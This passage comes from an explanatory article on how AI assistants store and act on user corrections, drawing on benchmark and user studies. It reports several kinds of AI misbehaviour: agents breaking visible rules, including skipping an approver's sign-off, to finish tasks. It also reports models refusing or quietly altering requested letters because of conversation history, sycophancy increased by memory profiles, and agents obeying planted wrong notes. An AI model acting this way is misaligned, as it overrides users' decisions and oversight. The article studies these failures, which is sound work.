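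Newer models did much better. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. The newest models from four developers also saved fewer claims than their predecessors, but they still failed more often when they had saved one (40.8%) than when they had not (16.8%).

### Four ways to undo a saved claim

Mao and colleagues tested several remedies, all on one model, MiniMax-M3. The user could take the claim back in conversation or ask the agent to correct or delete the note. Alternatively, an instruction could tell the agent to treat all its notes as unverified. Each remedy took two turns, between the original chat and the new session. These are the failure rates for questions on the same subject as the claim:

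| Remedy | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| Taking the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| Asking the agent to edit the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Treating all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

The fourth remedy was meant to keep the assistant from saving the claim in the first place. A strong instruction not to save it lowered the failure rate over all tasks from 35.3% to 29.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 36.5% to 29.9% in OpenClaw. A milder warning lowered it by only about two points.

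Editing the note worked better than retracting the claim, by a little over three points in each framework. Each figure is based on about 1,300 tasks, so a gap of that size could be chance in either framework alone, but finding it in both makes it more believable.

All these improvements look small partly because most runs had nothing to undo. In Hermes-Agent, MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in only 22.8% of runs. Its failure rate over all tasks was 35.3%, compared with 30.0% in the runs where it saved nothing. If *s* is the failure rate in runs with a saved claim, then

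$$0.228\,s + 0.772 \times 30.0\% = 35.3\%,$$

so *s* is about 53%. Removing the whole effect of the saved claims would therefore lower the overall rate by just 5.3 points, to 30.0%. Two turns of editing lowered it to 29.9%, which is as much as anyone could have hoped for.

After the editing, 75.2% of the saved claims were still in the notes. If editing helped only by removing claims, removing a quarter of them should have lowered the overall rate by about 1.3 points, but it fell by 5.4. OpenClaw showed the same pattern, with 76.5% of the claims remaining while the rate fell from 36.5% to 30.9%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

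The researchers detected saved claims partly by matching words between a note and the claim, which may explain much of the result. "User no longer believes that decluttering is destructive" shares most of its words with the original claim, so it could be counted as that claim despite meaning the opposite. Agents may also have added a general reminder to check the user's opinions, which would improve answers while leaving the old note in place. Mao and colleagues don't establish which of these happened. Researchers could test this by sorting the edited notes by whether the original claim was unchanged, marked as withdrawn or gone, then comparing failure rates.

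It matters to users whether an assistant corrects a note or deletes it, because the two serve different purposes. A note that marks an opinion as withdrawn may be ideal, since it can stop the assistant from picking up the same opinion again from an old chat. But a user who asks an agent to delete a medical detail probably doesn't want a new note saying that she no longer wants to discuss her diagnosis. OpenClaw keeps its memories in ordinary text files, so users can open them and check which it did. ChatGPT's summary page is a weaker check because it may be incomplete.

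Retracting a claim worked far better in the tests by Bensal and colleagues, where it cut Mem0's rate from 42.1% to 6.9%. The two studies used different models, questions and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but timing is probably part of the difference. In the tests by Bensal and colleagues, users retracted the claim in the conversation that Mem0 was about to process. In the study by Mao and colleagues, the user retracted it after the agent had had the chance to write its note, and the agent then had to connect the retraction with that note and change it.

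Treating every note as unverified gave the lowest failure rates, but it may also make an assistant worse at using correct notes, which Mao and colleagues didn't measure. The similar warning that Bensal and colleagues added to Mem0 lowered its score on the recall test slightly, from 73.6% to 72.6%, and was the only one of the three repairs to lower it. A user who has just corrected what the assistant has stored about her diet would also be annoyed if it treated the correction as another unverified note. These trials tested only MiniMax-M3, so nobody has shown how much any remedy would help a model like GPT-6 Sol, which fails much less often.

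### Deleted memories that seem to come back

Some ChatGPT users report that facts they had deleted turned up again in later conversations. These reports are not controlled tests, and a returning fact doesn't necessarily mean the deletion failed. ChatGPT may have found the fact in an old chat or another remaining copy, or the deletion may not have taken effect yet. Sometimes the assistant may be guessing. If a user deletes her home town but asks about trains from the local station, the assistant can work out where she lives without a stored memory.

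A convincing test would start with a detail that nobody could guess, such as an invented name for a sourdough starter. The tester would have ChatGPT save it, confirm that a new chat can use it, then delete it from every place OpenAI lists. After more than 30 days, when OpenAI's logs of deleted memories should be gone, she would ask about her baking in several new chats without mentioning the name. For comparison, she would also need one account that never received the name and another that kept it. The deletion worked if the name came back only in the account that kept it, but some trace survived if it also came back in the account that deleted it.

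If the name came back after being deleted, a data export like those Dash and colleagues used could help explain how. Their exports showed each write to memory next to the message that triggered it. A new write after the deletion would suggest that ChatGPT had learned the name again from a copy the tester missed. If the old memory reappeared with no new write, the deletion had probably failed. However, those exports recorded individual saved memories, and the newer background summary may be harder to trace. In that case, only OpenAI could determine the cause, by checking its records for the account.

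## When the correction is stored but not followed

An assistant can store a correction accurately and retrieve it at the right moment, but the model may still not follow it. *TellOnce* calls this the access–compliance gap.

### Measuring the gap

*TellOnce* uses 32 transcripts, each roughly a million tokens long, of one programmer working with coding agents over about two months. The researchers found 142 cases in which an agent's behavior conflicted with one of the programmer's corrections. They turned 19 of these cases into test tasks, left the programmer's preference out of each request, and wrote 29 checks on whether an agent followed it anyway. In one example, the programmer had complained about leftover debug files, so the test was whether the agent would remove its temporary files before finishing a later task.

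The other 123 cases supplied the stored memories. Six models then did the tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent had | Checks passed, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit conditions and checks during the work | 70.1% |

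Agents given no information about the programmer passed almost a third of the checks, presumably because some of the preferences are ordinary good practice. Showing them all the rules raised the pass rate by 23.4 percentage points, but they still failed 45% of the checks. Faulty extraction or retrieval can't explain those failures, because the researchers wrote the rules by hand and put all of them in the context window.

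Overlooking the right rule among 28 others doesn't seem to explain the violations either, because showing agents only the relevant rules didn't help. In the paper's larger tests with simulated users, the same change reduced violations by only 1 to 4.8 points.

Mem0's lower score is harder to interpret because Mem0 may have failed to retrieve some of the corrections and also worded them differently. The handwritten rule required the agent to remove debug files before stopping, while Mem0 recorded that the user "prefers cleanup of debug artifacts", which an agent could easily read as optional.

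The 16.1-point gain from relevant rules to checked rules also has two possible causes. Both conditions used the same preferences, but in the second, each rule came with criteria for when it applied and what counted as following it, and the agent's work was checked against those criteria. The comparison shows that the two changes together help, but it doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the checking.

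These results are based on 29 checks, so 16.1 points is between four and five checks per model. If the checks were a random sample of the programmer's preferences, any one of these scores could be off by up to about 18 points. The differences between conditions are more reliable because every condition used the same tasks, but the one-point difference between the all-rules and relevant-rules conditions is only about two results out of 174.

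The researchers chose to check preferences that agents had already violated and that kept causing friction, so agents would probably do better on an ordinary set of preferences. It seems safe to conclude that agents often break rules they can see, but the 45% failure rate is a poor forecast for other users. The researchers say the rates reflect this one user.

### Finishing the task first

In the *TellOnce* tests, some agents repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it. Others recognized a preference but treated it as less important than completing the task.

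*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) found the same priority in workplace tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as going ahead without an approver's sign-off. Almost all the violations by its 12 open models came after the agent had read the rule, and in most of the runs that the researchers judged, the agent had also written it down. Violations increased when the software told agents to finish and prompted them again whenever they stopped early. Agents broke rules stated by the user less often than rules in workplace documents. That is mildly encouraging for corrections, although a stored correction reaches the model as a note, not as something the user has just said.

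Compliance also depends on what the rule asks for. According to *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), every agent complied when told to add a step to its work, such as running a check or disclosing AI use. Agents did not follow instructions to undo what they had done, and stronger models were no more compliant, perhaps because they are better at finishing tasks. If personal assistants are similar, they should follow "add bookings to my calendar" more reliably than "don't book anything until I've agreed".

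Compliance can also decline as the work goes on. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that each additional function an agent wrote in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of following a simple instruction. At that rate, compliance that began at 90% would fall to about 83% after ten more functions. The decline was uneven, and the researchers detected it in only two of three tasks. The length of the instruction file, from 25 to 500 lines, made no detectable difference, which is more evidence against clutter as the main cause.

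### When the old preference is still there

When a system stores both an old preference and its correction, the model has to choose between them. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with conversations of about ten turns. In one of them, the user at first dislikes music theory and later wants to study chord progressions. The final question depends on the preference but doesn't mention that it has changed.

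With the full conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on the outdated preference 16.3% of the time. The rate rose to 41.4% with notes from Mem0 and 48.6% with notes from LightMem, another memory system. Five other methods raised it only to between 22% and 25%, so using notes doesn't always increase the rate this much. Mem0 cut the text the model had to read on this task from about 1,700 tokens to 400, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that compression can remove the cues a model needs to judge how to use a memory. Supplying the full conversation is easy after ten turns, but it isn't practical for a user with years of chats.

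They also sorted the results for Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, by what Mem0 had retrieved:

| What Mem0 retrieved | Share of cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old preference | 3.7% | 0% |
| Only the new preference | 28.0% | 53.1% |
| Both | 67.1% | 26.4% |

When the old preference was retrieved alongside the new one, Qwen3-8B answered correctly half as often as when only the new one was retrieved. If it had done equally well in both cases, its overall accuracy would have been about 50% instead of 33%. This is a rough estimate because the cases may have differed in difficulty, but it suggests that users should edit or delete the old note where they can, rather than just add a new one. Even with only the new preference, the model was wrong almost half the time.

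An old preference can also affect part of an answer. When one user wanted resources on Indian classical music theory, the agent recommended suitable ones but still tied them to the user's earlier interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms. A user could easily miss this or accept it as harmless.

Asking "Are you sure?" lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score over the benchmark's five tasks by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory setup. Its accuracy at choosing the current preference fell in every setup. As in Tran's trivia tests, an objection that doesn't include the right answer gives the model little information for correcting its own.

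Memory that only adds notes can be worse than no memory. *TEPA* (2026) simulated users whose feedback in the current session contradicted their long-term profiles. When their preferences reversed completely, an assistant with add-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for one with no memory. The old notes still matched the topic of each request, so the system kept retrieving them.

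Where the old preference is stored may matter too. Programmers often leave outdated lines in their coding agents' instruction files. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code was given a file with an instruction to report progress using one command, while all the project's existing code used another. It typically followed the file, then pointed out the mismatch in its final reply. The researchers attribute this to the software, which presents the file to the model as an instruction but the code only as the output of a tool. Similarly, if our former vegetarian once wrote "Always give me vegetarian recipes" in her custom instructions, a memory that she now eats meat might not override it, so she should check the instructions as well.

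### Knowing about a change without using it

People often mention a change without announcing it as a correction. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such scenarios for *STALE*. In one, a user who had said she lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The researchers asked directly whether the old fact still held, and separately made an ordinary request that depended on it.

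On changes like the move to Portland, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized that the old fact was out of date 92% of the time but took the change into account in 71% of the ordinary requests. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 76% and 39%. Chao and colleagues also built a memory system, CUPMem, that marks old notes as outdated before the user asks anything. With GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, it raised recognition from 30% to 91% but use of the new information only from 11% to 32%.

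These numbers probably overstate how often an explicit correction would fail, because Chao and colleagues excluded statements like "I no longer live in Seattle". But the numbers still show the same gap between recall and behavior that Feng and colleagues found.

Sun and He (2026) partly explain this in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*. A weekend plan for someone who has moved from Seattle to Austin can assume that the user still lives in Seattle without saying so, which leaves no false sentence to catch. They had models look for outdated assumptions in draft answers. The models found 44% to 100% of them when the question raised the old fact, but at most 38% in open-ended answers. Checking each draft against a list of known changes improved the overall score on the STALE scenarios by only 5 points, from 68.6% to 73.6%. A person reading the plan may also miss the assumption, particularly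 if she doesn't know which memory shaped the plan.

### Acting on the wrong memory

Besides giving corrections too little weight, models can give far too much weight to a wrong note. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents short notes recommending a plausible but wrong way to do a task. Across five models, the agent's first action followed the wrong note in 63% to 72% of cases.

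Stronger models followed the notes about as often as weaker ones, but their success rates fell more when they did. When Qwen3.5-27B followed the note, it succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% on the same tasks without the note. The smallest model's rate fell only from 23.4% to 21.3%, because it already failed most of those tasks without the note. These 77 tasks overstate the effect because Chen and colleagues chose tasks whose outcomes were sensitive to memory. On 231 new tasks chosen without regard to the results, the success rates of the four models they tested still fell by 9.5 to 26.0 points.

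Once a wrong note had led the two Qwen models off course, they returned to the path they would have taken without it in only 7% to 15% of cases. In some of the new tasks, the note included an instruction to ignore an explicit correction on the web page. Three of the four models failed all of these tasks, including Gemini 3 Flash, which had completed 23.2% of them without the note.

This seems to contradict *TellOnce*, where agents followed too few of the stored rules. The results probably differ because the wrong notes recommended an action that seemed to advance the task, while many of the programmer's rules added work that an agent could skip and still finish. It fits this explanation that losses were largest when the note pointed to a prominent, wrong option right beside the correct one. Neither study tested the explanation directly, and the planted notes were not corrections from users.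 But if it is right, an outdated note like "have groceries delivered to the York address" is more urgent to fix than an outdated note about restaurant preferences, because an agent can act on it immediately.

Telling the model to distrust its memory also makes it perform worse when that memory would help, an effect Mao and colleagues did not measure in their study of saved claims. When Chen and colleagues added a warning to verify notes before acting on them, Qwen3.5-27B lost 17.2 points less from wrong notes but also gained 11.0 points less from helpful ones. Xiang and colleagues found that a similar instruction lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for personalization.

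### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI tests three abilities that it wants ChatGPT's memory to have. The first is recalling facts, such as which camera a user owns when she asks for compatible equipment. The second is following preferences, such as suggesting suitable meals to a vegetarian, and the third is staying current, such as no longer recommending restaurants in Singapore after a trip there has ended. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives these scores:

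| Ability | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and early dreaming | 2026: new dreaming system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | – | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

(A dash marks a score that The Decoder does not give.)

ChatGPT now follows preferences more than twice as often as it did with the 2024 system, at least on OpenAI's own examples. The recall and preference-following tests use different questions, so the 11.5-point difference between their 2026 results is not a measure of ChatGPT's access–compliance gap. Measuring that gap would require checking, for each preference ChatGPT failed to follow, whether the preference was in its context at the time. OpenAI also did not compare its three systems with ChatGPT without memory. Some meal suggestions will suit a vegetarian by chance, so the results are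 success rates and do not measure uptake.

As OpenAI describes them, none of the three tests involves a user correcting information ChatGPT already has. The test of staying current comes closest, but in that test the old information becomes wrong as time passes, without the user correcting it. OpenAI counts instructions like "don't bring up Stan again" among the preferences it wants ChatGPT to follow, but it doesn't describe a separate score for them.

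## When an update changes the wrong thing

Most of the failures described so far leave an assistant behaving much as it did before the correction. In a perverse update, the assistant's behavior changes, but against the user's intention or more broadly than she intended. Suppose our former vegetarian says that she eats meat now. The assistant would be applying the update too broadly if it then put bacon on the menu for Priya's birthday. It would be acting against her intention if it inferred from two years of lentil recipes that she didn't mean it, and replaced the chicken in her recipe with cauliflower without telling her.

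An update that changes the wrong thing can leave the user worse off than if the assistant had remembered nothing, whereas an ignored correction only leaves her where she started. So it is often useful to compare the assistant with one that has no memory. Mild examples of such updates are the notes that recorded a passing opinion as a fact and the unrequested changes that Chang and colleagues found in rewritten texts.

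Few of the experiments below involve a user correcting an assistant. Most give a model a preference, a lesson or a long conversation and record how that affects its later work. They are still relevant to corrections because a correction, once stored, is another preference or lesson in the assistant's memory.

### A narrow correction applied everywhere

Users' corrections often apply to only one kind of situation, as in "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found that a model given such feedback in its prompt also applied it where it was irrelevant. Existing training methods had the same problem. Methods that made the model follow the feedback better where it applied also changed its answers more elsewhere.

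They tested this with three kinds of request. If the user wants only code in reply to specific Python coding questions, a request to write a queue in Python is in scope, and "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" is clearly out of scope. The hard cases are near misses, such as asking whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, which mentions Python but needs an answer in words. The requests about Priya's meals in the invented dinner test were also near misses.

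The remedy that Stephan and colleagues proposed, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into training data. GPT-4 writes requests inside the scope and near misses outside it, and an existing collection supplies unrelated requests. The model answers them all, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Further training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{prefer}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{keep}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{keep}}(\text{near misses}).$$

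The first term falls as the model learns to prefer the revised answers to its original ones. The other two stay low if it keeps giving its original answers outside the scope, and the weights *λ* set how heavily training penalizes unwanted changes. C3PO followed the feedback about as well as prompting did and reduced overgeneralization by 30%. The models are outdated now, but the formula still shows what ordinary corrections leave out. A user who writes "Don't use emojis" states what should change but rarely thinks to mention what should stay the same, which the two *keep* terms specify.

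Later methods try to decide which parts of a correction are worth storing. A comment on a draft might ask for shorter paragraphs, which the user probably always wants, and for a client's name in the first line, which she wants only this time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Keep*, trained small Qwen models to split feedback into single rules and store only those likely to be useful again. With simulated feedback on five writing tasks, their method beat the best alternative by 1.1 to 1.6 points on average. Asking untrained models to do the same sorting did not consistently beat storing no rules. For one of the three models, the best untrained method was to ignore the user's history.

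*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) separates requirements that every valid answer must meet from optional extras. Under its sorting instructions, a user's later request for something is not evidence that the original task required it. This distinction is especially important when one person's feedback trains a model that everyone shares.

### Preferences that don't belong in the answer

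A user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help her sleep. Memory software is likely to retrieve her preference because it concerns music, and the model may then recommend fast tracks. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark that measures this kind of mistake. In its simplest version, the model receives one request and one preference, and has to decide whether to ignore the preference, let it support a more general answer, or let it dominate the answer.

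| | Right when the preference should be ignored | Right when it should support the answer | Right when it should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

When the preference was irrelevant, three of the four models were right less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing among the three options, even though they were prompted to judge whether the preference applied. This suggests a strong tendency to use whatever is in the context, rather than mere uncertainty. Given three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people rejected all of them 75% of the time. GPT-5 never did, and the best of the other models did so 12% of the time.

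Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Four models are weak evidence for that, especially since the smallest one had the lowest score in the first column. None of the four is current, and GPT-4.1 wrote the requests and preferences, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a real assistant makes this mistake. However, the researchers found the same kinds of error in a large commercial assistant, so the problem isn't confined to the benchmark.

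They also tried a fix that works backward from the user's wording. Let *q* be the request, *m* the stored preferences and *i* a possible intention, such as wanting rhythmic music or wanting any music that helps. Then

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m) \times P(i \mid m).$$

The first factor is how likely a user with that intention would be to phrase the request this way. Someone who wanted drums at bedtime would probably have said so, which counts against using the preference. The second factor is how plausible the intention is, given what the user generally likes. In practice, a model ranks the possible intentions on each factor, and the method picks the one with the best combined rank.

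On cases from the commercial assistant, the method used every preference correctly 73.4% of the time, compared with 48.2% for an ordinary prompt. Adding a reminder to check whether each preference applied lowered the rate to 12.6%. In other studies, warnings about memory have had mixed effects.

Correcting a preference doesn't remove this risk, because the assistant can misapply the new preference just as it did the old one. Our user, who got unwanted tofu suggestions for years, could now get steakhouse recommendations for a lunch with Priya. Stating when the new preference applies gives the model information it can use, although RPEval does not test how much this helps.

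### Lessons that outlast the task

Agents also write corrections for themselves. After a failure, an agent can store a rule about what to avoid and consult it in later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents should keep such rules or only the raw records of what happened. Three open models did household chores, online shopping and school science experiments, all in simulation. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 practice tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agent new tasks.

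| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Rules, summaries and other written advice | 49.0% |
| Both the advice and the raw records | 49.3% |
| Raw records only | 53.5% |
| Raw records, with fresh advice for a task when useful, discarded afterward | 59.9% |

Memory helped a little more than the paper's title suggests. ReAct, a standard agent that keeps nothing between tasks, averaged about 41%, and agents that stored only advice beat it in all nine combinations of model and task. But agents that stored both advice and records could do worse than ReAct. Llama 4 Scout succeeded on 9.4% of the science tasks with ReAct, 20.0% with records alone, and 7.2% with both.

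The agents in the last row also learned when advice was worth writing, so they differed from the others in more than one way. Another comparison changed only whether agents kept the advice after using it. Discarding it raised success rates in all four settings tested, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama 4 Scout on household chores, from 26.7% to 54.7%.

An invented example in the paper helps explain why. An agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. In similar tasks, it had tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, put a potato on the table before heating it, and searched cupboards for a microwave that was in plain view. The agent turns these failures into three avoidance rules: hold the food before heating it, heat it before serving it, and don't search cupboards for the microwave. All three help with the egg. But the third would be bad advice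 in a kitchen where the microwave is in a cupboard, and a short stored rule may leave out the conditions it depended on.

Avoidance rules are the advice most like a user saying "don't do that again". Agents that could choose their approach used these rules for 14% to 29% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. In a separate test with one model, always using avoidance rules was never the best fixed approach. Household chores went better with general plans, and shopping went better with patterns copied from past successes.

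Deleting a bad rule may not end its influence. If an agent follows a rule against searching cupboards, its records will contain many kitchens where it never looked in a cupboard. When it writes new advice from those records, it may produce the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction. Their evidence is only suggestive. In most of six settings, rules were more likely to be associated with failure if they came from records made under other rules associated with failure, but difficult tasks could produce the same pattern.

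In one direct test, deliberately wrong rules did little immediate harm. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of 30 app-based tasks with no rules and 20% with wrong ones, a difference of about one task. With useful rules, it completed 40%. Vetting rules had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 checked each shopping rule before the agent stored it, success rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that relied on stored advice. Adding the vetted rules to an agent that normally discarded its advice lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

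These agents learned from their own attempts, so the results don't mean that an assistant should discard what users tell it. If anything, like Kwon's arithmetic tests, they support keeping the user's own words so the assistant can work out again what follows from them.

### When history overrides an instruction

An assistant that knows a user well may let its accumulated picture of her override her current instruction without permission. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) calls this relational schema lock-in. It is roughly the reverse of sycophancy, in which an assistant gives too much weight to what the user says now.

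Yang investigated this problem in three studies, beginning with 118 public reports of assistants that used a shared history or interfered with what a user wanted. In one report, a user asked for an image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, described the request as procrastination and refused. Another assistant refused technical help because the user had once mentioned sleeping badly. These reports show that people encounter the problem, but not how often, because Yang searched for complaints like these.

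The second study tested six models. Each model spent ten rounds discussing a difficult staffing decision with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee named Alex. The executive then changed their mind and asked for a letter either offering Alex the job back or announcing an outside search for a replacement. Yang ran this test 45 times per model. In a separate test, each model helped a founder consider taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board.

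| Model | Delivered the staffing letter (of 45) | Delivered letters with unrequested changes | Board email: as asked / decision changed / withheld (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 of 26 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 of 34 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 of 44 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 of 44 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

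The five models that Yang could retest wrote all 130 staffing letters he requested when the conversation was removed, so the history clearly caused the failures in models like Claude. In most of its failures, Claude asked for an explanation before it would write anything. Kimi usually just refused.

The 71 altered staffing letters are weaker evidence because most changes added an apology or a conciliatory tone, and a model might well apologize to Alex without any history. The board emails are stronger evidence. In 36 of the 90 runs, the model wrote an email announcing a pause or delay, although the founder had decided to keep the company private. GPT complied fully when measured by delivered letters, but it never wrote the board email as asked.

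When the executive asked for an opinion, the models gave one based on the conversation in 268 of 270 cases, including models that had already delivered the letter. They differed in whether they acted on that opinion without being asked.

The third study measured the effect on people, using a scripted assistant instead of a live model. Each of 360 participants managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with the assistant on a letter urging others to invest. After the lead investor pulled out $6,000, participants chose to withdraw completely and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant then responded in one of six ways:

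| What the assistant did | Sent any letter | Sent the cancellation they had requested | Finally said they preferred to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's earlier reasons | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
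| Openly resisted, citing the history | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

In the last group, 45 of 60 people (75%) sent the suspension letter. Of those 45, 11 still said afterward that they meant to cancel. Participants could read the whole letter and ask for changes, but nothing marked it as different from what they had requested. They rated this assistant as no more likely to question their decision than the one that obeyed. When the assistant resisted openly, far fewer people sent a letter, but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

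The other 34 people who sent the suspension letter said they now preferred to suspend. Some had probably changed their minds because of the letter, but 43.3% of the people whose assistant obeyed also ended up preferring suspension. The investment was imaginary, and many participants weren't firmly committed to their decision.

### Should the assistant ask first?

A friend who had helped write the first letter would probably ask "Are you sure?" before writing the second. The experiment supports this view more than it might seem to. Of the 60 people whose assistant obeyed, 53 sent the cancellation letter, and 26 of the 60 later preferred suspension. Only seven hadn't sent the letter, so at least 19 of those 26 had. A question beforehand might have helped some of them.

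This doesn't justify the substituted letter. Yang asked people about their final intentions only after they had sent their letters, so the letters may have shaped the intentions they seemed to match. Asking the user openly would let her decide without having to catch an unmarked substitution herself.

Questions can still deter users from acting. Offering a view reduced sending to about the same level as open resistance, even though participants could decline the offer and proceed. Of the 61 people who received the offer, 37 accepted it. Yang suggests reserving such checks for decisions with high enough stakes, which seems right. An assistant could reasonably ask before it cancels an investment, but a user who has just said that she eats meat should not have to justify choosing roast chicken.

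Users can welcome an assistant's refusal when it follows a rule they set. One programmer in the public reports wanted to learn how to design a project independently, so he told his assistant at the start not to write complete code. When he later asked for a complete class, it declined, and he was delighted. Users can explicitly ask an assistant to question later requests, with an instruction such as "If I ask you to cancel a subscription, check with me first." Without a rule like that, the assistant should normally follow the latest instruction.

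It is uncertain how far these results apply to memory features. The models in the second study had the whole conversation in their context window, not a stored profile, and the users gave no reason for changing their minds. A short explanation might have reduced the resistance or prompted further objections.

### Profiles that make an assistant more agreeable

A stored profile can also change behavior that the user never tried to adjust. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students at American colleges for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, presented at the CHI 2026 conference. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

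Each model answered without any context, with a student's conversations, and with a short memory profile based on those conversations:

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
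| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

These are estimates from a small group of students, and the judging model's ratings matched those of most human raters 81.5% of the time. Llama's results are particularly uncertain because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of students' conversations that made it produce nonsense. Still, an increase of 45 points is too large to dismiss. The results for GPT 5.1, the most recent of the five models, show that a profile doesn't have to have this effect, at least when it is built in this simple way. The study did not test the memory features of commercial assistants.

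It isn't clear that the facts in the profile caused the increase in agreement. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Adding unrelated synthetic conversations also increased agreement, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In the MIT News article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports Jain's suggestion that a conversation's length may sometimes have more effect than its content.

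If that is right, a user could correct every fact in her profile and still have an assistant that is too ready to take her side.

The facts did matter when the students asked about politics. Two of the models explained government policies, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. Conversations made the match closer only if the model could infer those views accurately. When the inference was very accurate, ratings rose by between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale. Correcting a model's wrong guess about a user's politics might therefore change its explanations, though perhaps not in a desirable way, since they may slant toward the user's real opinions instead.

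In a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, personalization had much less effect on how people felt about an assistant. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots for daily conversations about their relationships. One had summaries of earlier sessions, another had a profile based on a survey, and the third had no personal information. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five days and passed at least one of two attention checks.

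As the days passed, participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups, so Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increases to repeated use. Participants could tell which chatbots were personalized but were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from them.

People whose chatbot had memory increased their sharing of personal details faster and accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, although these findings were exploratory. After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalization. The memory chatbot had no stored facts yet, so its instructions to personalize are a more likely cause. Jain and colleagues suspected something similar in their own study.

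The two studies are compatible. Akbulut and colleagues asked what people thought of the chatbot and did not measure sycophancy, while Jain and colleagues examined the chatbot's advice. An assistant could give more flattering advice without its user feeling closer to it or noticing the change.

For advice that matters, a user can run the same kind of repeated test on memory, comparing ordinary new chats with temporary chats that have memory off. If the assistant keeps telling her that she did nothing wrong only when memory is on, she should probably trust the answers it gives with memory off.

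## Correcting by rating answers or retraining the model

Pooled feedback and per-user fine-tuning can change a model's weights, not just the text it receives. They are easy to confuse because both feel like teaching the assistant, but pooled feedback may change it for everyone, and per-user fine-tuning only for one person.

### From a click to a new model

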